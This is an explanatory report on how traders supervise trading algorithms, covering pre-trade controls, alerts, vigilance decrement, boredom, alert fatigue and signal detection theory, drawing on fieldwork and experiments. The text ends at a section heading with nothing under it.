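# Vigilance, Boredom and Alert Fatigue Among Traders Who Supervise Algorithms

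## What does supervising a trading algorithm involve?

A trading algorithm is software that decides on or carries out orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. People still set the software up, watch it while it runs and step in when it goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. Pilots and power-station operators have done it for decades, and traders took it up later. *Cultures of High-frequency Trading* (Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert, 2016) describes a shift from electronic "hand" trading, in which a person clicked a mouse for each order, to programs that both decide on and send orders. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, treats professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

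A trader supervising an algorithm has nothing to correct for long stretches, and many of the warnings need no action. When something does go wrong, there is little time to respond. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a mistyped order at Citigroup's London arm in May 2022 put US$1.4bn of unwanted sales into European markets in about 15 minutes.

EU law counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets even one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. ESMA applies the term even to desks where a trader authorises every order before it goes out.

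### From strategy to exchange

If a pension fund wants to sell 400,000 shares in one company, selling them all at once would push the price down, so the fund passes the job to a broker. An execution trader there enters the share, the quantity and the choice of algorithm into an order management system. This is the parent order. An execution algorithm then cuts it into small child orders, which *Material Signals* (MacKenzie, 2018) explains are harder for other participants to detect. A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, for example, sizes each child order by how many of the shares have usually changed hands at that time of day. Finally, a router sends the child orders to exchanges. At Citigroup, three separate systems handled order entry, splitting and routing. The trader's best chance to check the order is before pressing "execute", because after that the child orders leave without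 further approval.

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading at speeds far beyond human reaction, usually with a firm's own money. There is no client and no parent order to type in. The algorithm responds to patterns in market data, which practitioners call signals. A typical signal is a move in share-index futures, which usually comes slightly before the same move in the shares. One of MacKenzie's interviewees put the necessary response time at under a microsecond in October 2016, whereas five microseconds had been fast enough in December 2011. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to press a key on seeing a light, and in that time an algorithm working at the 2016 speed could respond some 200,000 times. Nobody inspects an HFT order before it is sent. People influence the trading either earlier, through the code and the limits, or later, from a screen that shows what the algorithm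 has already done.

Every order, of either kind, should meet pre-trade controls before it reaches the exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6 and which the UK has kept, requires several of them:

- price collars, which block orders too far from a set price range
- caps on the value and the volume of an order
- caps on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange
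- throttles on repeated execution, which switch a system off after a preset number of repeats until a designated member of staff switches it on again

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade their own capital. It found that many run these checks at an internal gateway, which stops an order that fails a check from leaving the firm. Brokers and exchanges add their own checks. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body, FIA, recommends a maximum order size at the firm, the broker and the exchange. When an algorithm splits a parent order into smaller child orders, each child can pass a size limit that the parent breaks. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent, each child and the running total.

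A hard block stops an order that fails a check, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block stops the order with a warning that the trader may override. Suppose a desk sets its soft block at $20m and its hard block at $100m. The trader can confirm a $30m order after seeing the warning, but cannot send a $300m order. ESMA reads the rules as requiring firms to have hard blocks, and it strongly recommends soft blocks. It also suggests that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details.

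RTS 6 lets a firm override a hard block in exceptional circumstances, but the trader cannot do this alone, because the firm's risk function must verify the trade and a designated person must authorise it. A soft block involves no second person, so it catches a mistake only if the trader reads the warning and thinks about it. This makes soft blocks especially important to the study of attention.

### What the supervisor watches and can do

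Once an algorithm is running, its supervisor mostly watches numbers that should stay within a familiar range. The supervisor first checks how much the firm owns or owes in each instrument, and whether those positions match what the strategy should be holding. The supervisor also watches profit and loss, because a strategy that loses money faster than its design allows may be faulty even when every technical indicator looks normal. Other numbers to watch are the rates at which the algorithm sends orders and the exchange rejects them. A burst of rejections can mean that the software is using the wrong limit or price.

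Supervisors also have to watch the data feeds and connections that the algorithm depends on. A data feed can stop or go stale while the algorithm keeps trading on old prices. Connections to exchanges send regular "heartbeat" messages, and a missing heartbeat means a lost connection. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) says heartbeats may be enough for outside connections but calls for more inside the firm, including checks for excessive or unexpected messages, overloaded machines and components that have stopped working. Supervisors follow the news as well, because a sudden price move may have an ordinary explanation, such as a central bank announcement, or may have been caused by the firm's own trading.

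If something looks wrong, the supervisor's mildest response is to change a parameter, for example by reducing the order size, widening the quoted spread or tightening the position limit. The supervisor can also pause one strategy and leave the rest running, or cancel open orders. The most drastic response is the kill switch, which halts all trading for a trader, a desk or a firm and typically cancels its open orders. FIA's 2024 guide treats the kill switch as a last resort and its use as a matter of judgement. It recommends that trading firms build their own kill switches, which both the trader and the person responsible for risk can operate.

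Stopping an algorithm can add risk. If someone halts it after it has bought shares but before it has sold futures against them, the firm is left with an unhedged position. Automatically withdrawing a firm's orders when its connection drops, known as "cancel-on-disconnect", also adds risk for some firms, so FIA wants exchanges to keep it optional. RTS 6 requires that firms be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions. A supervisor who sees a doubtful signal therefore has no action that is safe in every case, and might understandably wait for a second sign.

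### Who watches, and who receives which alert

At least three jobs involve this kind of watching, and evidence about one doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

A trader at an HFT firm looks after strategies that trade the firm's own money, and may have helped to design them. In *Limn*, the sociologist Christian Borch lists developing, testing, refining and monitoring algorithms among the work people still do in these markets. Knowing how a strategy was designed should help a trader recognise when it behaves oddly, though perhaps less so in future. Borch's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) is about machine-learning systems that generate their own trading strategies and can be opaque even to their designers.

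An execution trader at a bank or broker handles other people's orders. The trader chooses an algorithm built by colleagues or vendors, enters the order details and monitors progress. This work has more manual steps than HFT, so execution traders have more chances to mistype something and more soft blocks to answer.

Support and risk staff monitor other people's algorithms, often many at once. RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader and can challenge them. ESMA says the head of the trading desk is not independent enough for the second role, and an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader, though it may well see a technical fault first.

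Alerts, which are system signals that something needs a person's attention, reach these people by different routes. The table combines the rules with Citigroup's arrangements, as described by the Prudential Regulation Authority. Other firms will differ in detail.

| Alert | What happens to the order | Who receives the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard block | It stops, and the trader cannot release it | The trader, on entering the order |
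| Soft block | It waits for the trader's decision | The trader; ESMA also wants real-time monitoring staff to see it |
| Suspension inside the algorithm | It waits until someone resumes it | At Citigroup, the electronic execution desk and a separate risk-control team |
| Information alert | It goes ahead | At Citigroup, the desk that looked after the algorithms |
| Real-time monitoring alert | It may already have traded | The trader in charge and the risk function |
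| Market-abuse alert | It has usually traded already, often the day before | Surveillance and compliance staff |

RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring alerts to appear within five seconds of the event. That is a short time for a person, but a faulty Citigroup order in May 2021 produced about 600 child orders a second, or some 3,000 in five seconds. Handling market-abuse alerts is more like working through an investigator's caseload than supervising live trading. The FCA found that at some firms a small number of staff were responsible for a significant volume of these alerts, which is evidence of strain among compliance staff, not traders.

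### Ways for attention to fail

Suppose a price feed freezes at 10:40 and an algorithm keeps quoting the outdated price. A trader is on duty, but the fault goes uncorrected for ten minutes. Psychologists have several terms for what might have happened, and people often use them as if they meant the same thing.

Vigilance is sustained attention to a source of information in order to detect rare, unpredictable events. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection, or the slowing of response, as a monitoring task goes on. For example, a trader who has been watching since 7:00 might be facing the right screen and not notice that a number has stopped changing, even though the same trader would have caught it at 7:15.

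Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be engaged but failing to engage with the task at hand. The vigilance decrement is a change in performance, and either can occur without the other. At 10:40, one bored trader might be reading football news, while another might be adjusting the strategy's parameters for something to do and notice the frozen feed as a result.

Automation complacency means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. An example is a trader who never looks at the feed panel because the feed has worked for eight months. But if the feed fails only once in ten years, and a second system cuts off trading when it does, checking the panel once an hour may be sensible, and a trader who misses the one failure was unlucky rather than complacent. Showing that a trader was complacent therefore requires some idea of how much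 checking would have been right, which the record of a single incident rarely provides.

Automation bias is relying on an automatic system's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a trader may notice that a price looks odd beside a competing quote but trust the feed because its status light is green. Automation bias overlaps with complacency when the only "advice" is the absence of a warning. It is clearest when the person had contrary information and followed the system anyway.

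Alert fatigue is when people respond to alerts more slowly, less thoroughly or not at all after seeing many that needed no action. In this version of the example, the system does flag a stale price at 10:40, but it is the fortieth such message of the morning. The other thirty-nine cleared by themselves, and the trader closes this one within a second. Despite the name, alert fatigue has little to do with tiredness, and a well-rested trader can show it at nine in the morning. It also differs from an alarm flood, the process industries' term for a period when alarms (their word for alerts) arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. A flood of three hundred warnings in six seconds would overwhelm even someone who had never seen a false one.

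A tired trader misses the fault, a complacent one does not look, and one with alert fatigue sees the warning and dismisses it. In all three cases, an outsider sees only that there was a fault and nobody acted. A firm that responds by adding another alert may help the first two traders but make things worse for the third.

### Where the evidence comes from

Interviews and fieldwork give the closest view of the traders themselves. MacKenzie interviewed 194 market participants, 54 of them HFT practitioners. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) combines 189 interviews with fieldwork inside one trading firm, and *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (Borch and Lange, 2016) draws on both interviews with high-frequency traders and observation of them. Studies like these can show what the working day consists of and how traders explain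 their own habits, but not how often something happens, such as the share of faults that a trader misses in the fourth hour. They are also limited by what interviewees choose to disclose, and MacKenzie did not press for proprietary details.

Incident records and enforcement notices give a better account of the order of events. A good one gives times to the second, the number of alerts and the desk that received them. But regulators write them about failures, so there is mostly no public record of the times when somebody read the warning and cancelled the order. They are also better at establishing that a person did not respond than why, since "did not escalate" is compatible with almost everything in the frozen-feed example.

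Rulebooks and industry guides describe how monitoring should work, so they are weak evidence of how it actually works. The FCA's review is closer to actual practice, but it started from firms' self-assessments.

Only experiments can separate the causes of missed faults. A researcher can introduce a fault at a known moment, vary the length of the watch or the proportion of false alerts, and count what people miss. Most of the relevant experiments studied pilots, control-room operators or students at a screen, so applying their results to traders is an inference. That inference is stronger when the experimental task closely resembles the trader's.

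## What do traders do while their algorithms run normally?

While their algorithms run normally, traders write code, adjust settings, check the news, talk to contacts at other firms and monitor the software by sight or sound. How much of the day they spend just watching depends on the firm. In some firms the person supervising an algorithm is also programming the next one, while in others an operator watches the monitors and someone else does the programming.

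Most of the evidence in this section comes from a few sociologists who visited trading firms or interviewed their staff between 2011 and 2016. They were studying secrecy, emotion, the body and the organisation of work, and they recorded details about attention mostly in passing. None of them set out to measure boredom or count the events that traders missed. Their studies are still useful because they describe ordinary days, which enforcement notices leave out.

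### Who got into the trading rooms

*Automation and Affect*, a 2018 chapter by Seyfert, covers the most firms. It draws on visits to 25 companies in Europe, North America and Asia between 2014 and 2016, and on conversations with about 50 people. Most of them worked at HFT firms with between five and a hundred employees. The group included quantitative researchers, financial engineers and IT staff as well as the traders who operated the desks, so fewer than 50 supervised algorithms. With an average of two people per company, there was also little chance to check one person's account against a colleague's.

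For *Markets, Bodies, Rhythms*, Borch, Bondo Hansen and Lange (2015) followed a Wall Street high-frequency trading firm for six weeks in spring 2014 and went back that October. They also interviewed 22 current or former high-frequency traders, and more than 40 other people connected with the business, in Chicago, London and New York. They studied how traders fit their bodies to the pace of markets and machines, so they recorded details such as sleep, toilet breaks and vibrating phones.

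Lange's *Organizational Ignorance* (2016) reports on five HFT firms and 82 interviews, with visits lasting from a few hours to six weeks. The longest visit is probably the same six-week stay, and Lange also co-wrote *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (*Socio-Economic Review*, 2017). A habit reported in all three papers may therefore have been observed only once, at one firm.

An earlier set of interviews comes from a UK government project on the future of computer trading. For *Structured interviews of computer-based traders*, Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012) approached more than 60 market participants in late 2011 and completed 14 interviews. The interviewees were senior, and some did not trade at all, so they were partly describing other people's work.

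At first, firms did not let Lange watch traders during the busiest hours, usually before noon, or look at the displays of their running algorithms. Most traders had also fitted their screens with filters that hid the code from anyone not sitting directly in front. Lange could therefore often see a trader facing a screen but not what was on it, and so could not tell whether the trader had missed something. Lange adds that the account partly reflects what the traders wanted a researcher to hear and see. It also combines material from several firms to protect identities, so readers cannot link a practice to a particular desk.

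Seyfert ran into similar obstacles. Firms restricted access to the trading desk and treated the arrangement of the screens as proprietary. One interview with a head of trading took place during the lunch break. The same person organised the changeover between shifts, so the traders grew visibly irritated as the interview shortened their lunch. Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert, in *On studying algorithms ethnographically*, call financial algorithms "objects of ignorance" that jeopardise the categories and methods of traditional ethnography.

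### Keeping someone at the desk

Most of the firms Seyfert spoke to traded in both Europe and North America and ran their desks from 7am to 8pm GMT. In the more complex set-ups, three groups of traders worked one after another, and a trader who went to lunch or to the toilet needed a replacement. Seyfert describes the organisation as almost military.

Seyfert does not give the length of a shift. If three equal shifts covered the thirteen hours, each would last about four hours and twenty minutes, which is long compared with the watches in experiments on the vigilance decrement. The shifts may have overlapped, or people may have swapped tasks within them. The arrangement ensures that somebody is present, but not that this person is still paying attention in the fourth hour. A stand-in who takes over for five minutes also has to pick up the state of the whole desk very quickly.

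The American traders whom Borch and colleagues followed had longer hours to cover, because their futures market was open 23 hours a day. Some developed and monitored algorithms by day and others by night. Traders often disliked handing over an algorithm they had built, because monitoring it well takes a detailed understanding of how it works. They also had to trust their colleague to raise the alarm in time if something looked abnormal.

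Seyfert found that traders who supervise an algorithm may know little about its code, and mainly need to know what behaviour to expect from it. Many of Lange's interviewees knew less than Lange had assumed. When Lange asked how their systems worked, they often said they didn't know. Lange suspected they were being evasive until a lawyer who served the industry explained that they might be telling the truth.

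The fastest firms divide knowledge among their staff so that nobody can leave with a whole strategy. A trader typically devises the strategy, developers who see only fragments of it write the code, and a separate team manages risk and capital, setting price limits and the losses at which the system should stop. One trader told Lange, in effect, that he knew in theory what should be inside the software but would be lost if he opened it.

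Someone in that position has to judge an algorithm by comparing its current behaviour with its usual behaviour. That should work well for faults that produce strange behaviour, such as a burst of rejected orders, but badly for faults that leave the behaviour looking normal. This is an inference from how the firms divided the work, since Lange did not record which faults people caught.

Borch and colleagues report that it was "not uncommon" for night traders to fall asleep during their shift, which they attribute to the body's natural rhythms. This is direct evidence of sleepiness among people who supervise algorithms, but it is very vague. They don't say how often it happened, whether they saw it themselves, or whether anything went wrong while somebody slept. They also report that traders described the ideal colleague as a "machine" who could work on code for two days without sleep, and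 that some used "optimizing" substances, which the paper does not name, to keep up.

Borch and colleagues heard many stories about traders so fixated on their algorithms that they would not go to the toilet. Such stories are better evidence of what traders admire than of what they normally do. A manager of a trading group described a more relaxed standard, under which nobody could be away for three hours without checking the algorithm. The manager was presumably speaking loosely, but three hours is far longer than the five seconds within which RTS 6 requires a real-time alert to appear.

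When they were away from their desks, many traders relied on a phone application to alert them to anything abnormal. Borch and colleagues report that these alerts regularly interrupted their interviews. A phone would vibrate or flash, and the trader would glance at it, apologise, and hurry back to the desk to check the algorithm.

These traders answered alerts at once, even when it meant walking out of a conversation, so they did not appear to have alert fatigue. But the researchers do not report how many alerts a trader received in a day, or how many turned out to matter. They could see an alert only when a phone visibly went off in front of them, and a trader alone at a desk might treat the same message quite differently. Some traders may also have answered quickly because an alert gave them a polite reason to leave the interview.

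A former chief technology officer of a major HFT firm told Borch and colleagues about sometimes pulling the plug without warning the staff, partly to see whether they could react fast enough and partly to teach new staff to cope with a breakdown without punching their screens or shouting at colleagues. The drill covered responding to a failure much better than detecting one, because noticing a power cut doesn't require sustained attention. A stale price in one window out of twenty would have tested detection better, but the officer did not mention trying anything like this.

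### Eyes and ears

Seyfert found internal email and Twitter comments on the screens alongside the trading figures, connection data and news that a supervisor has to follow. Each monitor can hold several windows, and some firms curve the monitors around the trader's body. Traders cope by scanning the windows in a regular order.

Traders who check their windows in a regular order can be slow to notice a change. Suppose a trader has twelve windows and looks at each for five seconds, so a full round takes a minute. If something changes in a window just after the trader looks away, the trader won't see it for another 55 seconds.

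Several of the firms Seyfert studied used sounds to help traders notice events sooner. Their software played a different sound for each kind of event, so traders knew to look at the relevant screen before its usual turn. In one trading room, a doorbell meant a small trade, a steam engine meant a large one, and a siren meant that the system had submitted an order and immediately cancelled it. Each firm had its own set of sounds. One had used animal noises but switched to more industrial sounds after traders complained that they felt as if they were working in a zoo.

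Most of these noises report routine business and require no response, so they are not really alerts. But error warnings are mixed in with them, and the trader has to pick them out from the door bells and steam engines. The constant noise may keep traders in touch with the system, as Seyfert believes, and an odd sound may stand out against it. Or traders may learn to stop hearing it. Seyfert's fieldwork doesn't show which is right, because nobody played the traders a warning and timed their response.

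The best example of how sound can alert people is the head of trading at one firm, who did not follow the markets on screen but could hear the trading room from an adjoining office. On Seyfert's first visit, the manager said it was a slow day and pointed out how quiet it was. During a later interview, an algorithm sold about 1,500 lots (a lot is the standard unit in which a market trades) and made its designated noise. The manager jumped up and went to double-check with the person at the screen.

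A second person, busy with something else in another room, noticed a large trade and checked it within moments. Few scenes in this literature come as close to a direct observation of supervision working, but it is limited evidence, because Seyfert does not suggest that anything was wrong with the trade, and a sale of that size made a conspicuous noise of its own. The manager's remark about the slow day is in some ways more interesting, because a quiet room can mean either that the market is slow or that an algorithm has lost its connection and stopped trading. A normal level of noise does not prove that all is well either, since an algorithm that keeps trading on a frozen price feed will go on making its usual sounds.

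Other trading rooms were much quieter. Borch and colleagues describe HFT rooms as strikingly silent, with traders behind their screens and sometimes behind walls. In some of these rooms, the software played the sound of an old cash register whenever an algorithm made a solid profit. Because the sound marked only profits, a trader who relied on it would have had to notice a problem from its absence. Lange heard no such sounds in the first firm described in *Organizational Ignorance*, where revealing winning or losing trades would have conflicted with the general secrecy.

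The privacy filters and walls also make it much harder for traders to spot a problem on a colleague's screen, as they might on an open desk. Help from colleagues can matter a lot. One fund manager interviewed by Beunza and colleagues learned of the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, because a couple of traders in the room shouted to ask what was going on. The manager said that chat messages lighting up were usually the first sign of such an event. Without this talk, the manager would probably have taken the fall for a typing error or a glitch and expected prices to bounce back.

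This is one person's recollection from about a year and a half later, but it is valuable because it shows that a trader can see an event without taking it seriously. The price fall was on the screen, and the manager treated it as important because other people were alarmed. The manager also pointed out that it was evening in Europe, so the friends normally worth calling had probably left their desks. A night trader in a silent room has even fewer people to ask.

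### What fills the quiet hours

Borch and colleagues observed one trader who sat facing two sets of screens. The trader paid hardly any attention to the first set, which displayed the market's bids and offers in the electronic order book. The trader looked mostly at the second set, six screens that showed the trader's own running algorithms, their code, and graphs such as yield curves, which plot interest rates against the length of a loan.

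For these traders, working with algorithms meant both programming new ones and catching bugs in the old ones, so it would be unfair to call this inattention. The six screens showed the code as well as the algorithms the trader was supervising. The traders also talked about algorithms, programming languages and software, and hardly ever about what the market was doing. When Lange arrived for an appointment at one firm, the trader Lange had come to see was bent over a keyboard, and a colleague explained that he was coding and that Lange would have to wait. The others were joking and discussing the latest regulations and lawsuits.

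A trader like this supervises algorithms while doing a demanding job. Programming could help by keeping the trader awake, at the desk and thinking about how the algorithm should behave. But it could also hurt, because a trader concentrating on a bug may not look up for some time. The fieldwork is consistent with either effect. Deciding between them would require comparing how quickly traders notice a fault when they are coding and when they are only watching.

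Traders have good reasons not to watch everything. In *Cognition in High-frequency Trading*, Beverungen and Lange (2018) discuss what they call the costs of consciousness. Media theorists often use HFT as an example of how computers can exploit a "missing half-second" in human perception. Beverungen and Lange object that traders are not simply at the mercy of this delay, because they develop "modes of awareness" that take the cost of conscious attention into account. The trader who ignored the order book is plausibly an example. A quote is long out of date by the time a person has taken it in, so it makes sense to save attention for things that change more slowly, such as the state of the algorithm.

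Traders who do less programming spend more time on settings. In the interviews by Beunza and colleagues, one executive said that traders constantly tweak how much weight the system gives to each input, and called those weights the "secret sauce". Another executive's firm had generally fully automated systems. It called its traders "anti-traders" because their job was to wind down the firm's positions when the market behaved abnormally or a system went down. That job sounds much more like a classic monitoring task, with long periods of nothing and then a decision to stop. Some of the stopping is automatic. A third interviewee explained that when the market moves in a way the model can't account for, the model's confidence drops and it sells out of its positions.

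Scheduled events also break up the day. The high-frequency traders in *Markets, Bodies, Rhythms* usually suspended their algorithms around important economic announcements because the market's reaction was too hard to predict. One said that such numbers come out a few times a day, almost every day, and that his firm would withdraw its bids and offers and resume after a while. Announcements are sometimes late. Seyfert gives the example of 6 March 2015, when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its jobs data about 62 seconds after the scheduled time. An automated system set up to treat the figures as already published could have traded on that false premise, so a trader had to delay it or change its parameters.

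Between announcements, a trader may react to news that the software can't interpret. One of Seyfert's interviewees said that in response to rumours or takeover bids, the trader would widen the spread, look for more information and, as a last resort, stop quoting. Another said that an operator might occasionally trade manually to take an opportunity that was too big for the system.

Seyfert uses examples like these to argue that automation binds humans more tightly to the machines, through more screens, more sounds and frequent interventions. This contradicts the common view that automation pushes humans out of trading or leaves them to look on calmly. If Seyfert is right, the comparison with a bored guard in front of a security camera is misleading.

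The argument is reasonable about whether traders are present, since Seyfert came across only one system that traded almost unattended, and that was in a slow market. It is less convincing about how busy they were. Seyfert gives no count of interventions per shift, and interviewees asked about their work will naturally describe the moments when they did something. Many of the examples also concern announcements and market openings, whose times are known in advance. Vigilance concerns unscheduled events, and a trader who is wide awake for the jobs data at half past one can be half asleep at eleven.

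Later fieldwork suggests that supervising algorithms still takes a lot of human work, at least in sports betting. Willems and Hafermalz (2021), in *Distributed seeing*, studied traders at a sports-betting company. They found that the traders and their algorithms each had a specific, incomplete view of the market, and that people had to do "mending work" to fit these views together. They also warn that the technology brings new vulnerabilities into the organisation. Sports betting differs from finance, for example because a match has a known start and finish, but such active work fits Seyfert's traders better than it fits the anti-traders.

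### Are these traders bored?

Neither Seyfert nor Borch and colleagues quote a trader who complains of boredom, but traders may still get bored. These researchers weren't studying boredom, and the questionnaire that Beunza and colleagues used was about technology, innovation, practices, social networks, risks and the future. Traders also have little reason to tell a visitor that their work is dull, especially if their boss is nearby.

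The calm that Lange and others noticed is also weak evidence of boredom, since a silent trader behind a screen may be bored or absorbed in a programming problem. The sleeping night traders suggest boredom more strongly, because it is easier to nod off when nothing is happening. But night work makes people sleepy even when their jobs are interesting, and Borch and colleagues attribute the traders' sleepiness to the body clock.

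If boredom is the failure to engage with the task at hand, whether a trader is bored depends on which task is meant. A trader who spends the morning writing a new algorithm probably isn't bored, but may be neglecting the old one. A dedicated operator, who watches software that other people built and stops it if necessary, has fewer ways to stay occupied, so boredom should be more common among operators than among traders who program. This is a guess that could be tested, but the studies that describe both kinds of work did not test it.

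Traders talk much more readily about worry. Seyfert quotes the HFT trader Michael Halls-Moore, who said in a 2013 video interview that "There is no sipping Martinis really". Halls-Moore said he always worried about what a model might have left out, constantly measured its performance, and went through periods of losses that were never fun. Seyfert points out that a researcher who looks at the results afterwards can be as attached to the system and as anxious about it as someone who watches it trade live.

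Seyfert also quotes a 2010 essay by J. Roberts about quitting algorithmic trading to work on web start-ups. Roberts found trading extremely stressful even when a machine did it. Roberts wrote that a losing trade is twice as draining as a winning trade is rewarding, so the trader usually ends the day with a psychological deficit. If this were literally true and every trade counted the same, an algorithm would have to win more than two thirds of its trades for its supervisor to go home feeling better, though it can be very profitable with a much lower win rate. The factor of two seems to be an impression rather than a measurement, and somebody who has left a job is likely to remember its worst side. The account is still useful because it describes stress that doesn't come from having too little to do.

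A trader who must not leave, has nothing to correct and fears an expensive surprise may well feel both strain and boredom, but the two could affect supervision differently. Worry gives a trader a motive to keep checking, which works against automation complacency, though the trader may check the wrong things. Halls-Moore talks about performance, and a trader who looks at profit and loss every minute may hardly ever look at the data feeds panel.

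Worry also makes traders want to interfere, and *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* is largely about this urge. Borch and Lange found that high-frequency traders struggle to keep their emotions from interfering with their algorithms, and that they use self-discipline techniques to hold back. Seyfert summarises the ideal as a trader who trusts the system, keeps some distance from the market and resists the temptation to step in. Firms often justify automation on the grounds that algorithms feel no fear or greed, but a frightened supervisor who can change the settings can let both affect trading again.

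Some strategies make restraint particularly hard. Seyfert describes algorithms that accumulate small losses in normal times and earn large profits in rare market events. Suppose one loses $2,000 on 95 days out of 100 and makes $60,000 on each of the other five. It earns $110,000 overall, but its supervisor sees a loss almost every day. If the profitable days fall at random, the chance that the next 20 days will all be losses is always more than one in three. A supervisor who does the job properly will leave the algorithm alone during such a run, even though an algorithm with a real fault may also lose a little every day.

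Constantly tweaking the weights, as Beunza and colleagues heard about, is the job at a firm whose business is setting prices, but elsewhere it may be what traders are supposed to resist. The accounts of the urge to interfere attribute it to emotion, especially anxiety, and do not mention boredom, but none of the fieldwork rules boredom out. Someone who sees a trader change a setting on a quiet morning can't tell whether the trader has spotted something, is nervous about the losses or just wants something to do. The firm's logs could at least show whether the market had moved.

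## What does long, uneventful monitoring do to attention?

People get worse at monitoring the longer they do it. Psychologists first measured this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in the 1940s, and they still disagree about its cause. They tested volunteers and pilots rather than traders.

### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators became less attentive during a watch, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a black pointer jump forward about once a second on a large blank dial. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double jump, which happened twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, so only about one movement in 150 was a signal.

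The accuracy of Mackworth's participants fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly until the end of the test. If traders are similar, they spend most of a four-hour shift working after the steepest drop in accuracy.

In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out that Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

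The decrement can also slow people's reactions. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched for double jumps and also pressed a button at occasional flashes of light. As the session went on, they missed more jumps and reacted more slowly to the flashes. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. In 1978, researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration had 52 people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with ten changes to detect every half-hour. The time people took to notice a change increased significantly.

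Response time is probably the better measure for a trader. A double jump lasts only a moment, whereas a frozen price stays on the screen until someone acts on it. Donald Broadbent, a pioneer of this research, concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays visible. A trader in the third hour of a watch may therefore still notice the frozen price, but take, say, six minutes instead of two.

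### Seeing less or reporting less

Someone who misses a double jump may not have seen it, or may have half seen it and decided not to press the key. The number of detections alone can't show which. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticises vigilance research for still relying largely on single measures like this one, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) makes much the same complaint.

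Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities by also counting false alarms, which are reports of a signal that wasn't there. The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher an impression of how much it resembled a signal. Real signals give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions overlap, so the watcher has to adopt a cut-off and report whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how far apart the impressions of signals and non-signals are. The criterion, or c, measures how strict the cut-off is:

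d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Hits are the percentage of signals the watcher reports, and false alarms are the percentage of non-signals the watcher reports. The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. A positive c means the watcher is reluctant to report.

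Suppose a watcher starts with 80% hits and 5% false alarms. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and c is −½(0.84 − 1.64), or 0.40. An hour later, hits have fallen to 60% and false alarms to 1%. The new z values are 0.25 and −2.33, so d′ is still close to 2.5 but c has risen to 1.04. The watcher is no less able to see signals, but misses twice as many because they have become more reluctant to report them.

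The same fall in hits can have other causes, as these invented figures show:

| Watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 1.04 |
| Later, less able to tell signals from non-signals | 60% | 15% | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Later, as good as ever but looking away a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.03 | 0.76 |

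The last row can mislead researchers. Someone who looks away reports nothing during that time, so hits and false alarms both fall by a quarter. The formulas then wrongly indicate that the watcher both sees less well and has become stricter about what to report.

For a trader, a false alarm might mean pausing an algorithm that was working properly. That can leave the firm with an unhedged position, so traders have good reason to be reluctant to pause one. They could become more reluctant over a quiet morning even if they can still spot problems just as well.

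Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these changes explains the decrement. That year, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Raja Parasuraman later offered a way to reconcile the results. In his analysis, the criterion became stricter in every kind of task, but sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

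If this is right, a frozen price is hard to detect because the trader has to remember that the number was the same a few seconds ago. A competing quote next to it would help, since the trader could compare two numbers that are both on the screen. This is an inference from experiments with tones and flashes, and nobody in this literature tested it with prices.

In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them, including many that Parasuraman's rule would have excluded. Thomson and colleagues have since argued that much of this loss is an artefact. In an easy task, people make hardly any false alarms. If they then become more reluctant to report a signal, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall, so their calculated sensitivity drops.

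Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures from a series of words. For some participants, the series included lures (creatures without four legs), which gave the researchers more false alarms to measure. When they analysed only the targets and the lures, they found that participants had become less willing to respond (a stricter criterion), but their ability to tell targets from lures (sensitivity) had not declined.

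The decline in sensitivity looks small in the recent evidence that Klein and Feltmate review, though they think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never declines. In an experiment by Feltmate and colleagues, in which each person completed four full sessions, sensitivity fell from about 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a much larger data set from a similar task, other researchers first found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but a reanalysis that allowed for lapses found evidence of lapses instead. The people in the last row of the table may be more common than the earlier studies suggested.

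### Why detections fall

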